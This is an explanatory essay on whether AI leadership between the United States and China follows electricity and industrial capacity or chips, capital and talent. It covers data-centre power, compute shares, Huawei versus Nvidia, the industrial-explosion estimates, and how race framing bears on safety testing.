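# Whether AI leadership follows industrial and energy capacity, and how talk of a race affects safety

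## What it means for a country to lead in AI

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China. One debate is about whether the country with the largest industrial base (its capacity to make physical goods, from power equipment to chips and robots) and the largest energy supply will be the first to build AI that transforms the economy, or whether chips, capital, software or wide use matter more. Another is about what happens to investment in safety when people describe AI development as a race between states, and conduct it as one. Answering either question clearly requires defining "ahead", which people use in at least three senses.

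A country can lead in AI by having the best model, by having the most compute, or by getting the most economic and military use out of AI. A model is the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Compute is the computing capacity for training and running models, which depends on the number and quality of the chips and on the power to run them. A country can lead in use even if the models were built abroad and run on chips located there. Analysts compare models by their scores on standard tests and compute by counting chips. Use is much harder to measure because it includes everything from office work to weapons.

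In late 2026 the United States leads in models and compute but ranks much lower in how widely its people use AI. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and American compute at roughly seven times China's. Microsoft estimates every quarter what share of working-age people in each country use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In the second quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3 percent, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, and the United States ranked 21st with 33.0 percent, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. When the United States fell to 24th at the end of 2025, Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* concluded that leadership in innovation and infrastructure does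 not by itself bring broad adoption.

This ranking is a rough measure because it counts users, so a student asking for homework help counts as much as an engineer who hands whole projects to AI. It also excludes military use. The Finnish trade outlet ETN, in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, adds that the survey does not yet cover every new AI service, and that wider coverage in the next edition should raise China's figure in particular. The ranking is good evidence that a country's use of AI can differ from its standing in models and compute, but poor evidence about who gets the most value from AI.

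A country could also host a great many chips and still have no frontier model, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top laboratories. The location of chips is also a poor guide to who benefits from them. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have for some time rented capacity to Chinese firms, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so counting chips by territory leaves out compute that Chinese firms use abroad.

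### From electricity to a working model

The argument that AI leadership follows industrial and energy capacity is based on AI's physical needs. Electricity powers the data centres that house the chips used to train models and run them for users. Electricity, data centres and chips each have their own requirements, and a country can be strong in one and weak in another.

Large AI data centers need a lot of electricity in one place at almost all hours. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of the Stargate site that OpenAI is developing in Abilene, Texas, which will need roughly one gigawatt, about as much power as the city of Seattle. Developers connect such sites to the grid, build power plants beside them, or do both. The Abilene site starts on its own natural gas plant and connects to the grid later. Gas is popular because it is fairly cheap, and gas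 plants can run all day and are relatively quick to build. Within the United States, the need for power pushes the largest sites towards states such as Texas, with plentiful gas and lighter regulation.

The data centre's main task is to get power into the chips and heat out of them. Engineers pack the chips close together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the practical limit of air cooling at 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, above which operators pipe liquid to the chips. The paper also points out that a project with plenty of electricity can still fail because it cannot get a water permit.

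Much of the power entering a data center doesn't reach its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. In its estimate of total chip power, each watt for an AI chip requires 2.5 watts overall, including servers, networking and cooling. At those ratios, about 77 of every 100 megawatts entering the site reach the computing equipment, including about 40 that reach the AI chips.

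Chipmaking is the most geographically concentrated step in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The United States leads the world in compute but depends on factories that are mostly abroad.

During training, a model learns patterns from data through an enormous number of small calculations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. According to Epoch AI's figures, the 25,000 chips that probably trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could together perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, while Abilene could perform an estimated 2 × 10²¹. At those speeds, 10²⁶ calculations would take the GPT-4 chips about 154 days and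 Abilene about 14 hours, though no real training run sustains the full theoretical speed these figures assume. Training also requires an exceptionally fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one problem in step. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), it also needs storage that can feed them datasets on the scale of petabytes, or millions of gigabytes.

The final training run is also only a small part of developing a model. Ostrovsky presents estimates that it accounted for less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed approaches and unreleased models. A laboratory with more compute can therefore try more ideas as well as train a larger model, but it needs researchers with ideas worth trying.

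Running a trained model, called inference, takes little energy per request but a lot in total. A 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, by Ostrovsky's figures, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use substantially more. Inference can serve people far away almost as well as people nearby. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes around 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. A country can therefore use AI heavily with few chips of its own, as long as somebody abroad is willing to sell it access. An army, or a government that fears being cut off, may find that dependence hard to accept.

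According to Epoch AI's account of data centres, power determines where they are built, and over the next few years most will be in the handful of countries able to supply it. Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, observes that energy costs little compared with hardware, so operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Both can be true, because power can be a small part of the bill and still delay a project if the chips are ready now but a grid connection takes years. People disagree about how long such a shortage lasts in a rich country that wants to end it. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines, which suggests that money can shorten the wait, at least at that size.

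### Generating capacity and generation

Comparisons of national power supply use two quantities that are easy to confuse. Generating capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at once, in gigawatts. Generation is the energy they deliver over a period, for which the usual national unit is the terawatt-hour. The US Energy Information Administration explains the distinction in EIA's *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, and the arithmetic is simple. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plant with a capacity of one gigawatt that runs flat out all year generates

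1 GW × 8,760 h = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh.

Hardly any plant generates its theoretical maximum. The ratio of its actual output to that maximum is its capacity factor, which for solar and wind plants depends on how much sun and wind there is, by day and by season, according to EIA. If a one-gigawatt solar plant averages, say, a quarter of its maximum output, it generates about 2.2 terawatt-hours a year. Matching a one-gigawatt gas or nuclear plant that runs steadily at full output would take four gigawatts of solar panels and a way to store the midday surplus for the night. A country that adds mostly solar capacity will therefore look stronger in gigawatts than in terawatt-hours.

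Even careful writers confuse capacity with average output. Epoch AI compares the needs of American data centres with a national "power capacity" of about 500 gigawatts, but that figure is the average output. Large American plants generated 4,429 terawatt-hours in 2025, on EIA's preliminary count, which is an average of about 506 gigawatts over 8,760 hours. The combined capacity of the plants is far higher.

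A data centre needs energy all year round, and it needs the grid to have spare capacity during the few hours when everyone else's demand peaks. According to Ostrovsky, the American grid could free 76 gigawatts of capacity for data centres if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual energy use by only 0.25 percent. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

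### Transformative AI and the worth of being first

People care so much about which country leads in AI because the technology could be transformative, not just profitable. The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) brought the term "transformative AI" into use. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. His colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later wrote that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has weakened the comparison. The original Industrial Revolution changed how most people in the affected countries lived and worked. The definition is vague even when read as intended. *The Transformative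 Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that Karnofsky's examples, such as systems that outperform humans in a wide array of jobs, leave it unclear what a change on that scale would look like.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that the first developer of a technology keeps even after others have the technology too. For instance, the pioneer may have signed up customers who find it costly to switch, or taken the best sites and suppliers. Business researchers have studied the idea for decades and have grown wary of it. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) also describes four advantages of entering late. Late entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investment, wait until the technology and market are less uncertain, and use a change in the technology to enter by a new route. They may also face an incumbent that is too inflexible to respond. Lieberman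 later became, in the words of the UCLA Anderson Review, arguably the field's loudest sceptic. In AI, a developer can free-ride by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

Decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it for states as the ability to secure their preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the requirement changes over time, since a weapon that would have been sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Being able to destroy a rival is also not enough if the rival can destroy you in return.

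A country could build transformative AI first, and profit from being first, without coming close to dominating the world. To dominate, it would need a lead large enough to matter militarily. It would also have to turn that lead into weapons, or some other form of power, that could overcome even a nuclear deterrent, before its rivals caught up or took countermeasures. The United States did not come to dominate the world even though it was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949.

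*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts several of these steps. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Very advanced AI might be decisive against a country with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. Rivals may steal the model, and current security could not stop a determined state from doing so. Military strength may also continue to depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which would favour a country with many factories over one with a slightly better model.

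Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposing view in his essay *Situational Awareness*, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, a lead of months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. On this view, a modest first-mover advantage would become decisive before anybody could respond. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a small lead can become huge before others respond than about what a huge lead would be worth.

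### Why the value of a lead bears on safety

The more a laboratory thinks a lead in AI is worth, the stronger its reason to hurry, even if its belief is wrong. Suppose it can skip a month of safety testing, which would raise both its chance of finishing first and the chance of a disaster. The trade looks bad if finishing first brings a few years of good sales. But a much larger risk of disaster can seem worth taking to save the same month if finishing first brings control over the world's future, or keeps a hostile government from getting it.

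A lead also gives its holder time that it could use for safety work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes this case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where pacing means developing new capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, so they should keep their lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. She concludes that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". By that standard, no lead would ever be large enough for the US to start slowing down.

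Qian attributes part of the trouble to people confusing different kinds of leadership. Chinese models have repeatedly trailed American ones in tests, yet observers keep describing China as about to win because they count other strengths that they think sustain AI progress or show its effects. She argues that many of these strengths matter little to frontier capability, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. Wang, by contrast, thinks any account of the contest should include China's strength in electricity and building. Who is closer to the truth depends on how much a country's industrial and electrical strength adds to its AI capability.

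## The case that the largest industrial and energy base wins

The idea that industrial strength decides contests between states is much older than AI. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (Kennedy, 1988) follows the leading states from 1500 onwards and argues that, in the long run, their military power rose and fell with their economic strength relative to rivals. In the major coalition wars, the side that mobilised more productive resources usually won. A country with a smaller industrial base could win the opening campaigns, but a long war gave larger producers time to convert their factories to making weapons.

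Kennedy's own forecasts show how loosely the pattern holds over a few decades. He expected productive power to shift from the Soviet Union, the United States and Western Europe to Japan and China. The Soviet Union collapsed and China rose, but the United States recovered and Japan's growth stalled a few years after the book came out. The pattern also concerns the resources states mobilise, which can be much less than what they have. A large power grid helps a country in AI only if the country uses the power for AI and the contest lasts long enough for new construction to matter.

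### The electron gap

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) uses the phrase "electron gap" for China's lead over the United States in building electricity supply. The company reasons that a nation needs chips, data, energy and skilled people to produce compute, and that the United States is falling behind on energy. A month later its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, since in both documents it also asks for public financing and faster permits for the kind of sites it is building.

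In January 2026 Elon Musk said that on current trends China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute, because it would have the most power and would also "figure out the chips" (*Elon Musk says China will 'far exceed the rest of the world'*, 2026). He explained his reasoning a month later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The world's output of chips is growing roughly exponentially, he said, while electricity output is almost flat everywhere except China, so companies elsewhere will struggle to find power for their chips. He expects China to "utterly dominate" unless the United States makes a breakthrough in humanoid robots or data centres in space, both of which his own companies are working on.

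ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that by July Musk was telling The Economist that China had a "good chance" of leading the world in AI, and that only its lower computing power now prevented this. His forecast depends on China closing that gap, because electricity can't produce AI without chips.

Commentators in China make much the same case. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Li (2026) compares the rivalry to a wooden barrel, which can hold only as much as its shortest stave allows. In this comparison, America's shortest stave is electricity, which limits how fully it can use its better chips and models. Li argues that a grid's annual output matters less than whether it can deliver a lot of power at once and at a steady voltage, since small fluctuations can cause errors or knock equipment offline. China has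 a unified national grid and, by July 2026, had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines carrying cheap power from energy-rich provinces to the places that use it.

The Shanghai economist Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, bases his argument on price instead. He thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so customers will choose the cheapest service. He considers electricity the main cost of that service, and says Chinese solar power costs about two US cents per kilowatt-hour, though transmission can easily double that.

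Xie's premise about cost looks wrong, and the case for electricity is stronger if it rests on delay. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $175 million at two cents each and $700 million at eight. Lehane's letter puts the price of 10 gigawatts of OpenAI sites at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Even if everything in them lasted ten years, that would be $5 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly ten times the saving from the cheaper power.

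### From power to AI labour and back

The full argument involves a loop, which starts with a country that can build power plants, power lines and data centres quickly because it already has the factories that make the parts. In a January interview, Musk said China's solar factories can make about 1,500 gigawatts of panels a year (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). If he is right, one year's production could match all the generating capacity China plans to add to its grid between 2026 and 2030. With enough chips, the country can then turn the added power into compute.

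More compute gives a country more AI labour, meaning work that AI systems do in place of people. Once a developer has trained a capable model, the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips are available. Some copies can do AI research, and others can design machines, plan construction or manage factories.

AI labour raises physical production first by helping people work better and later by controlling robots. The robots can build more solar panels, power lines, chip factories and robots, which add to the country's original supply of power and compute. According to this argument, a country with a large industrial and energy base would gain at every step and use those gains to expand production further. But the cycle depends on every step working. A chip shortage would stop it early on, as would robots that still need constant human help at a later stage.

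### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, have tried to estimate how fast such a loop could run. Their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, is named for the rapid acceleration of physical production as AI and robots build more factories and robots. They expect this to start after the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, and to go more slowly at first, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model at once, while making millions of a new robot would take years.

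In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras so that an AI system could advise them in real time, and AI could reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They add a further factor of two because people who lose office jobs to AI could move into manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output.

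The factors may overlap, since the best workers are often productive partly because they work at the best firms. A factory that makes ten times as much also needs far more materials and probably far more electricity, and Davidson and Hadshar do not include these inputs in this estimate. If the tenfold gain is possible, a country with spare power and large mines and refineries could achieve more of it. Musk made a rough guess in the Patel interview that China refines about twice as much ore and other raw material as the rest of the world combined.

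The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. The measure of speed is then the doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of robots and other machines to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints billions by mistake). If all that value took the form of new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
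- **From robots.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do about $240,000 worth of work. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also means building new factories, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might bring it back to about one.

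The calculation from factories is generous because much manufacturing output, such as food and medicine, cannot be used to make anything else. Davidson and Hadshar give an initial doubling time on the order of one year in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and products in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. Later doublings should be faster as robots become cheaper to make. In a third stage, with very small machines, they might take only days or weeks.

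Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also arrives at a doubling time of about a year. In Forethought's episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), he discusses an estimate from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and asks how fast the whole system could grow if labour were free. This approach includes the supplying industries that a calculation about a single robot leaves out. Someone who reposted the episode on the EA Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The same is true of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. Both estimates assume that AI can already control machines as well as people can, and most of the doubt is about when that will happen.

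### Why the starting base would matter

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with owners redirecting existing factories to making robots, before anyone has to build new ones. This would favour whoever has the most factories. China is the world's largest manufacturer and installs more industrial robots each year than all other countries combined. When Musk said that robots would rescue American industry, Patel pointed out that the United States would need a manufacturing base to make them, and that China already makes more humanoid robots. Musk replied that a small number of robots could quickly start building others, but said only "Well, we'll see. Maybe" about who would reach that point first.

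A larger industrial base could outweigh a short lead in AI. China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. If its industrial capacity were larger by the same ratio, and capacity doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need to start its industrial explosion about 15 months earlier to draw level. Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories are only six to nine months ahead, so on these assumptions China would still have more capacity when its own explosion began, and would keep its advantage from then on. Faster doubling would shorten the head start needed, and the United States could still overtake China if its robots were better.

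This is probably the strongest form of the case, because under it the United States could build transformative AI first and still fall behind. In the Forethought episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win industrial dominance. Another episode is about whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar do not rank countries in their note, however, and the nation they think could gain a decisive advantage leads in both AI and robotics.

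### How far ahead China is

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Yew and Wen (2026) in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*. That was about a third of the world's electricity and 2.4 times the American total, a ratio that agrees with EIA's count. China's National Energy Administration reported 543 gigawatts of new generating capacity that year, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Since 2021 China has added more capacity than the United States has built in its history.

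| | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10,600 TWh | about 4,400 TWh | Yew and Wen |
| Capacity added, 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | Lehane |
| Electricity used by data centres | 170 TWh (2025) | 192 TWh (2024) | Li |
| Data centres' share of electricity use in 2030, higher forecasts | about 6% | 11.8% | Li |
| The same share, BloombergNEF forecasts | 2% | almost 7% | Energy Connects |

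American data centres used more electricity in 2024 than Chinese ones did in 2025, even though China had far more available. In Kennedy's terms, the United States has mobilised a larger share of a smaller base. These figures cover all computing, not just AI, but they suggest that the size of a country's grid is an unreliable guide to its AI strength.

Forecasts disagree on whether China will catch up with the United States by 2030. China's official projection is about 800 terawatt-hours, more than the 649 that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, expects for the United States. BloombergNEF forecasts that the United States will stay ahead, because China would need about three and a half times as much electricity overall to catch up.

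Musk told Patel that China's electricity output would pass three times America's in 2026. If American output stayed the same, China would have to generate about a quarter more than it did in 2025. The official projection for data centres implies that China will use roughly 13,300 terawatt-hours in 2030, three times what the United States generated in 2025, so Musk seems to be right that China is heading towards that multiple, but about four years too early on the date.

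He also treats electricity output as a rough proxy for industrial capacity, since factories run on electricity. The proxy is very rough, because smelting aluminium uses much more electricity per dollar of output than making aircraft, and homes and offices use electricity too.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Yew and Wen, while BloombergNEF's base case forecast is more than 3,400 gigawatts over five years. Building at the 2025 rate would add about 2,700 gigawatts in that time, so construction would slow by almost half under the plan and speed up by a quarter under the forecast.

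Part of the difference is that officials can exceed a plan, and this plan's annual target is lower than what China built in either 2024 or 2025. The two figures may also count different things. BloombergNEF expects China to add almost six times as much as the United States, which implies about 115 gigawatts a year there. That is more than double what the country added in 2024 and above even OpenAI's target. A broad definition of capacity could explain why both of BloombergNEF's numbers are so high. It seems safest to treat 300 gigawatts a year as a low estimate for China and 680 as a high one.

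### What slows the American grid

The developer of a new American data centre has to join a queue for grid power. The grid operator studies whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would require. Some utilities tell developers that the process will take years, according to Energy Connects, while the consultant David Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China".

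Li cites an analysis by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects American grid operators to serve only about 28 percent of more than 1,000 gigawatts of data-centre requests. This shortfall is less serious than it sounds, and delay is a bigger problem. The requests total about twice the average output of all large American power plants combined, and developers often apply in several places for a single project. Serving 28 percent would still mean about 280 gigawatts, while Berkeley Lab forecasts that all American data centres will use the equivalent of 74 gigawatts on average in 2030.

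New power lines take even longer. The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, Lehane's example, took 13 years to complete. Yew and Wen report that the International Energy Agency's usual range for advanced economies is four to eight years, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Among the scarcest components are transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and enter buildings safely. The United States imports many of them, some from China, so it partly depends on Chinese factories to close the electron gap. Skilled workers are scarce too. Over five years, OpenAI's building plans alone would require an estimated 20 percent of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialised electricians.

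Money and politics add to the delay. Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, reports Fishman's view that American investors want a return within three to five years, while power projects can take a decade to build and pay off. The Chinese state pays for capacity before anyone needs it and accepts that some projects will fail. Americans have also begun to oppose data centres near their homes. Li cites research that local resistance blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects in 2025. Texas has attracted some of the largest sites, but according to a November 2026 headline in Fortune, it has elected a governor who vowed a freeze on data centres. The freeze is still only a campaign promise, but it would be a bigger setback than a freeze in most other states.

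None of these limits is permanent. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies to Musk that flat electricity output is a policy choice the country can change, though he adds that economics is part of the reason too. Amazon is avoiding the queue at a Texas site by using a private 7.65-gigawatt gas plant, according to Li, but gas turbines are also in short supply. The United States can probably build faster than it does now, but not at China's pace within a few years.

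### How much of China's capacity is usable

One objection is that capacity figures exaggerate how much electricity China can use, because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum. If the 543 gigawatts added in 2025 average a fifth of their maximum output, they will deliver about 109 gigawatts. Most of that will go to industry, electric vehicles and other users, since BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for only 6 percent of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38 percent in the United States.

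Fishman made the boldest claim about spare Chinese power when he told Roytburg that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, compared with about 15 percent in American regional grids. A reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. It depends heavily on whether capacity includes the full rated output of every plant or only what the operator can rely on when demand is highest. A country with 100 gigawatts of coal plants, 100 gigawatts of solar panels and a peak demand of 100 gigawatts on winter evenings would have a margin of 100 percent by the first method and zero by the second.

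Fishman's comparison may mix the two. American plants have a rated capacity of 1,251 gigawatts, according to OpenAI, and an average output of about 506. If peak demand were one and a half times the average, rated capacity would exceed it by about 65 percent, far more than the 15 percent he gives. Such a large reserve in China is also hard to reconcile with events in 2021, when many provinces rationed electricity to factories because existing power plants could not deliver enough of it. The plants were short of coal and lost money by burning it at regulated prices.

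China could have plenty of electricity for AI even with a much smaller margin. Its data centres used an average of about 19 gigawatts in 2025. The high official projection for 2030 comes to about 91 gigawatts, less than the 109 that a single year's new plants might deliver. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by Energy Connects, expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the world's data-centre demand. Even if they are far off, a national shortage of electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI this decade.

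## The case that chips, capital and talent decide

China's spare electricity helps its AI industry only if the industry has chips to run and money to buy them. People who think chips decide the contest argue that China will remain short of them, because American export controls keep the best ones out and Chinese factories cannot make enough good ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes one of the strongest cases for this view. It assumes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make four million of them in 2027, and calculates that these would still provide only about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output, down from 5 percent in 2025.

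People who hold this view often cite capital and talent, along with chips, as American strengths. The United States is far ahead in chips and capital, but China may already have more of the top researchers.

### Who has the compute

Because chips differ so much in power, analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. This measures theoretical speed and leaves out memory, networking and software.

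Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This ratio of about seven to one matches Dan Wang's estimate. The shares are based on customs records and production data, so they show where chips went, not who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

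China's share is less certain than the United States' because so many of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Based on these figures, China could have had about 7 to 13 percent of the world's compute at that time. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) also treat their Chinese data as a lower bound, since it includes only verified systems. Even at 13 percent, China would have less than a fifth as much compute as the United States.

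China has much more data-centre capacity than its share of AI compute suggests. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts about 24 gigawatts of working capacity there and 56 in the United States, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). China has 43 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about 14 percent as much AI compute, partly because many data centres hold ordinary servers and partly because China's AI chips are weaker.

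The gap does not seem to be closing yet. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects the compute available to China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents now to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. But the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China could nearly double its compute and still lose share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* instead assumes that China's share, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

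### Capital

Goldman Sachs projects that the five big American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites these projections, along with growth estimates of more than 80 percent a year for the Chinese companies and about 76 percent for the American ones. At 80 and 76 percent, the 7.5-to-one ratio would shrink by about 2 percent a year.

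Private investment in AI is even more lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out Chinese state spending, which totalled an estimated $900 billion over the past decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. But state money may buy less than private money. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises China's industrial policy for allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently, though it predicts that state support will help Chinese firms overall.

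China's spending is low partly because its companies can't buy all the chips they want. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls, between its introduction in 2024 and the American ban in April 2025. They would probably spend much more today if they could buy freely. America's advantages in capital and chips are therefore linked, and an end to the chip shortage would probably narrow both.

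The American lead in spending may also be hard to extend. Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building compute even faster would require dramatic economic changes.

### Talent

About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the trend of the past ten years continues, China could have twice as many as the United States by 2028.

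These figures depend on who counts as a top researcher. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a similar comparison by The Economist, which uses data from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sorts researchers by where they work. Conference data probably undercounts people at companies that keep their best work secret, including the leading American laboratories. Patents are a worse guide. China accounts for nearly 70 percent of AI patents granted worldwide, but MUFG reports that Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications internationally, so most are reviewed only in China.

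Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that talent explains the American lead, though it may help explain why the lead is so small. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training models as China, which by itself would give American models a lead of about 13 months. It puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributes the difference to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. China's government rejects that accusation. Skilled researchers who get more out of each chip could also account for some of the difference.

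A sixteenfold advantage in compute seems to give a lead of about a year at the frontier. That is a small lead for so much compute, but the extra compute matters more for putting AI to work than for having the best model, because a country with seven times the compute can run roughly seven times as many copies of a similar model.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic performs the calculations, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of memory beside it, supplies data quickly enough to keep the logic busy. Huawei has trouble getting enough of either at the quality Nvidia can buy. The most detailed comparison of the two companies is *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) by Epoch AI, which gives these estimates for 2026:

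| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed, quadrillion 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Price | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |
| AI chips of all types, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total compute, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so it produces less than 4 percent as much total computing power. The values most favorable to Huawei within Epoch AI's uncertainty would raise that to 6 percent. In 8-bit operations, Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

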